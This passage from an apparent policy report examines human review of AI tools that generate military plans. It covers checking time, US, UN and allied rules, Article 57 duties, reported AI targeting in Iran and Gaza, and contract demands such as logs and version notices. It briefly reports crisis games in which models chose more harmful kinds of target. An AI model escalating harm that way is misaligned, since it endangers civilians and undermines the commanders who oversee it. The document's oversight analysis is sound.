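The tool saves time only if the headquarters limits how many plans it accepts. If a careful check takes five minutes, one officer needs 50 minutes to check ten plans, however fast the tool wrote them. People in DASH-2 took about 16 minutes to write three COAs, so writing and checking three without the tool would take about 31 minutes. Generating and checking three with the tool would take just over 15 minutes.

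Suppose the commander has to decide in 20 minutes and the tool has produced ten plans. Something has to give.

| Choice | What happens | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer options | One officer checks four plans | Nobody reads the other six, and the best plan may be among them |
| More reviewers | Three officers share the ten plans | Two more officers leave other work, and nobody has read all ten |
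| Lighter checks | One officer spends two minutes on each plan | More faults get through |
| A later decision | One officer checks all ten, and the commander decides 30 minutes late | An enemy column moving at 20 km/h gets ten kilometres closer |

Lighter checks let more faulty plans through, and the staff may not notice. Suppose one plan in ten is faulty, a five-minute check catches 70 per cent of faults and a two-minute check catches 40 per cent. If the staff never rejects a sound plan, the chance that a plan which passes is faulty rises from about 3 per cent with the longer check to about 6 per cent with the shorter one. The staff sees ten options instead of four, but roughly doubles its risk of choosing a faulty one.

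If the staff checks fewer options, someone must also decide which ones to check. If they take the tool's top four, the scoring rule determines which plans they check. It would be better to ask the tool for the best plan of each of four different kinds, much like the groups in the Swedish program.

The commander should choose which of these drawbacks to accept before the plans arrive. Otherwise a busy staff will probably drift into lighter checks, because only that option needs nobody's permission. More practice won't solve the problem if plans keep arriving faster than the staff can check them. A list of ten plans every half hour gives one reviewer 100 minutes of work per hour, so the backlog grows by 40 minutes every hour.

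### Whether US rules reach planning tools

The best-known American standard is in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the directive covers only weapon systems, and software that gives a staff a ranked list of COAs is not normally a weapon, so an officer who wants more time to check the list probably can't rely on it. The directive could apply if a tool sent its chosen plan straight to armed drones, because lawyers might then treat the tool as part of the weapon.

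Even for weapons, "appropriate" is vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. Just Security, a law and policy journal, lists rival phrases, including "meaningful human control" and "effective human control", but none of them specifies how long a commander should spend reviewing a plan.

President Trump also gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update the directive, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). By early December, about three months after the deadline, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new text. The memorandum also holds commanders accountable at every level, but that passage is about civil liberties and privacy and doesn't cover a commander who approves a lawful but unworkable river crossing.

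Congress could extend the standard. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Its relevant sections cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so a final version might apply to planning tools. The act was still a bill in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

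The Pentagon's existing guidance for AI projects in general is weaker. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, including monitoring after a tool enters service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a congressional watchdog's survey of officials on ten projects, some of them meant to improve tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the tool in use. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered too few of the more than 300 projects to show how common these gaps are, but a school shouldn't assume that somebody else has checked the tool.

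### International texts and allied policy

The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI is more useful to course designers. As Kahn and colleagues quote it, states should train people who "use or approve the use of" military AI to understand what it can and can't do, which should reduce automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024. It isn't legally binding, but it covers military AI in general, including planning tools. Because the recommendation includes people who approve the use of AI, a school that trains planners but not the commanders who approve their plans has met only half of it.

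UN negotiators have concentrated on weapons. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by a group of government experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target. A tool that only recommends courses of action falls outside that description.

Some of the group's ideas would still suit a planning staff. In its May 2025 draft, the group told states to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". That paragraph was still in the draft in March 2026, when Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) argued for making the text legally binding.

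The group agreed a final report on 4 September 2026, after late cuts. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the two countries had negotiators remove a requirement that a person verify targets selected by AI, along with the words "predictably" and "reliably". Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a fuller Ukrainian account of the *Post*'s report, describes about 15 hours of changes on the last day, which came too fast for smaller delegations to answer.

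In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a later meeting, the group's chair says the agreed text still requires human judgement and control. He mentions measures to reduce risk but doesn't name automation bias, so instructors should check the adopted wording before citing the May 2025 paragraph. Russia said at the same meeting that each state should choose its own form of human control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey says for the record that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations.

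In November, governments gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Students who start staff college in 2027 will probably graduate before that is decided.

Allied officers may use different phrases for the same idea. An Australian Army article on The Cove compares the American, British and NATO wording and finds that all three rest on the same body of law. Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. It also has a broader principle that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The broader British principle and NATO's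 principles apply to AI in general, including planning tools, but a headquarters must work out what "appropriate" means. The inspector's table above is one way to do so.

### What the law asks of people who plan attacks

The law of armed conflict binds commanders whatever software they use. Its most relevant rules are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. The article applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes staff officers as well as the commander. They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also choose means and methods that limit harm to civilians, and refrain from an attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

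The article also says that if attacks on several targets would bring a similar military advantage, the attacker should choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. A staff can't make that comparison if the tool shows only its top-ranked plan or leaves civilian harm out of its score. The United States has not joined the protocol and doesn't accept every rule in it as binding, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

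What is "feasible" depends partly on time. A commander under fire may reasonably check less than one who has all night. It is much harder to argue that a check was impossible if the only obstacle was having ten plans to review because the headquarters had asked for that many.

Commanders can also be criminally responsible for crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. This doctrine doesn't fit software well, because a program is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. The commander answers for his or her own decision to rely on it. An honest mistake based on reasonable information is usually not a war crime. But if the log shows that the tool labelled three schools as barracks last month, a commander who approves a fourth supposed barracks as a target without checking it will have trouble showing that the mistake was reasonable.

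Officers below the commander must also answer for their own work. The intelligence officer is responsible for the reports that went into the tool, and whoever accepted the software is responsible for having read its test record. A headquarters should record these names, because otherwise everyone may assume that the commander's signature covers their part.

### Human review in Iran and Gaza

Most of what outsiders know about AI in recent wars concerns target selection, which means deciding whether a particular building or person may be attacked. Planning is a different task that involves working out what the force should do, in what order and for what purpose. Wood and colleagues also treat systems that nominate targets separately from those that help with logistics. Wartime reports about targeting can show how human review comes under pressure, but not how well staffs review COAs.

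In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. According to Glavcom's account of the *Washington Post* report, US forces also used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Checking each target for five minutes would take about 83 hours of work, which four people on duty around the clock could do in that time. Whether the review was real depends on how many people did it and what they could look up, and neither is public.

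The Pentagon's assurances lack the same figures. In NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, an official says that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The human's part in a decision could still be anything from an hour of argument to a single click of approval.

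The same report covers a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon opened an investigation. The report does not link AI to the choice of target, and some targeting experts it cites think more automation could help, for instance by checking targets against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. This evidence does not justify teaching Minab as an AI failure.

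The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text predicts a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It warns against over-reliance on AI and keeps commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area. A commander could therefore be responsible for the timing of an action that someone else's software started.

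There is less reporting on planning in the Iran war. Vincent describes a tool that read incoming State Department cables for US Transportation Command's political adviser and summarised those that might affect its work, such as changes in overflight permission. Staff had previously gone through hundreds of pages by hand. An omission could be dangerous even in this task, which sounds much safer than choosing targets. If the tool missed a cable in which a country closed its airspace, planners could send aircraft on a route they weren't allowed to fly, and a reviewer who read only the summary would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

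The dispute over Gaza is sharper. Israel has used Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which helps search for suspected fighters. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing six intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

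Kahn and colleagues, citing later *Washington Post* reporting, think the account of reviews lasting only seconds was probably wrong. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders chose to accept. Neither account rests on records that outsiders can inspect, so the length of a typical review remains in dispute.

If the later account is right, the most important human decision was the choice of confidence level, made before anyone reviewed an individual name. A commander who accepts a lower level lets more wrong names through, even if the analyst follows the procedure faithfully. The weight a planning tool gives to friendly losses has a similar effect.

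### Decisions to keep in human hands

A commander can leave routes, timings and fuel calculations largely to a tool, because the staff can check them. Choices about the operation's purpose and acceptable losses have no correct answer for the tool to find. The entries below continue the river-crossing example, using invented limits.

| Decision | What the commander writes down | What the tool can work out |
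| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Hold the road junction so that the division can pass through tomorrow | Routes and crossing times |
| Acceptable losses | Ask me before choosing a plan likely to lose more than 20 vehicles | The order in which companies cross |
| Risk to civilians | No attack on the power station without a harm estimate and my approval | Which plans pass near homes or hospitals, for a person to check |
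| Escalation | No fire across the international border | Which plans come close to that limit |
| The criteria | Speed 0.5, low losses 0.3, ease of supply 0.2; only I may change them | The scores |

Some of these decisions don't belong to the commander alone. A brigade commander can decide how many vehicles to risk for a junction, but higher headquarters and, ultimately, elected leaders normally decide whether to fire across a border. The tool's settings should show which limits were set above the brigade, so that nobody at the brigade relaxes one to get a better score.

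A commander who gives a search program a limit on losses also needs to set a weight for losses below that limit. If losing up to 20 vehicles carries no penalty, the program may choose a plan that loses 20 over one that loses five because it arrives two minutes earlier.

The commander's approval should also cover only one version of a plan. In the crisis games described earlier, the models chose more harmful kinds of target as the games went on. If a revision adds a new kind of target or a border crossing, or raises expected losses, the staff should take it back to the commander. The operations officer can approve minor changes, such as moving a fuel stop.

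### What to require from suppliers

A headquarters can't give its commander the right information if the supplier doesn't provide it, so the demands belong in the contract:

- **Logs.** The tool records the prompt, documents, settings, model version, discarded options and times. The staff can export the record without the supplier's help.
- **Test records.** The supplier reports every test of the version in use, including the conditions, the number of missions, who judged the plans and what went wrong in each failure.
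- **Visible scoring rules.** The staff can see and change the weights, and can read a list of what the score leaves out.
- **Notice of changes.** The version number appears on every plan, and the supplier reruns an agreed set of missions before an update reaches a headquarters.

The White House memorandum already requires contracts or other measures to stop a company from materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. But an official in Washington may know about an update that a brigade hasn't heard of, so each plan still needs to show the system's version number.

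MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes another precedent. Since September 2026, Pentagon teams that use AI to write or test software have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. Approved AI services must let designated authorities audit their use. The instruction applies to software, not military plans, but it would be odd for an army to know which model wrote a tool's code without knowing the same about a plan of attack.

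If a language model ranks the plans directly, suppliers can't show a scoring rule. They should say so and provide results from repeated runs instead. A buyer can test the other promises before paying by changing the weight on friendly losses to see whether the ranking changes, and by asking for the full record of an earlier plan.

### When checking costs more than it saves

Some people object that this review will be nominal. They argue that a tool offering options within seconds encourages officers to decide just as fast, and that a tired officer with another list waiting will approve an option without checking it. The backlog calculation supports them, because 100 minutes of checking doesn't fit into an hour, however willing the reviewers are. On this view, an army that can't provide enough reviewers should slow the tool down or stop claiming that a person decides.

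Others argue that delay kills people, and that if a tool plans better than a staff, commanders should use its plans without waiting. The Pentagon already applies part of this reasoning to equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delaying a counter-drone system alongside the risk of using it. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. That may be sensible for buying drone defences, but a headquarters should ask for a one-line reason whether a commander accepts or rejects a plan, because requiring one only for rejection would make acceptance the easy choice.

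Whether staff should check an AI-generated plan under fire depends partly on how often the tool's plans are faulty, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one soldier in a unit dies every 20 minutes until the unit receives a plan to withdraw, and a faulty plan would lead to ten more deaths than a sound one. A five-minute check would then lead to 0.25 more deaths on average because of the delay. If 10 per cent of the tool's plans are faulty and the check catches 70 per cent of faults, it saves 0.7 lives on average, so the staff should check. If only 3 per cent are faulty, the check saves 0.21 lives, slightly fewer than are lost during the delay.

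Checking breaks even at a fault rate of about 3.6 per cent. The best tool in DASH-3 had a fault rate of 3 per cent on carefully prepared data, and nobody knows whether it would stay below 3.6 in a real war. The calculation also overstates the value of checking, because it assumes that the staff has a sound replacement ready and never rejects a good plan. For a unit under fire, present evidence doesn't show whether checking is worthwhile. For a campaign plan that will run for months, a five-minute delay does almost no harm and a fault could kill thousands of people, so checking is worthwhile even with an excellent tool.

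Even with a better AI planner, someone would still have to decide how many soldiers to risk for the road junction. When there is no time to ask, as with an incoming missile, the commander has to make such decisions in advance by setting limits. A headquarters can do the same for its plans by drawing up a list before the operation, which the commander signs and answers for. The list sets out which decisions always get a full check, which get a ten-minute check and which the staff may accept from the tool unchecked.
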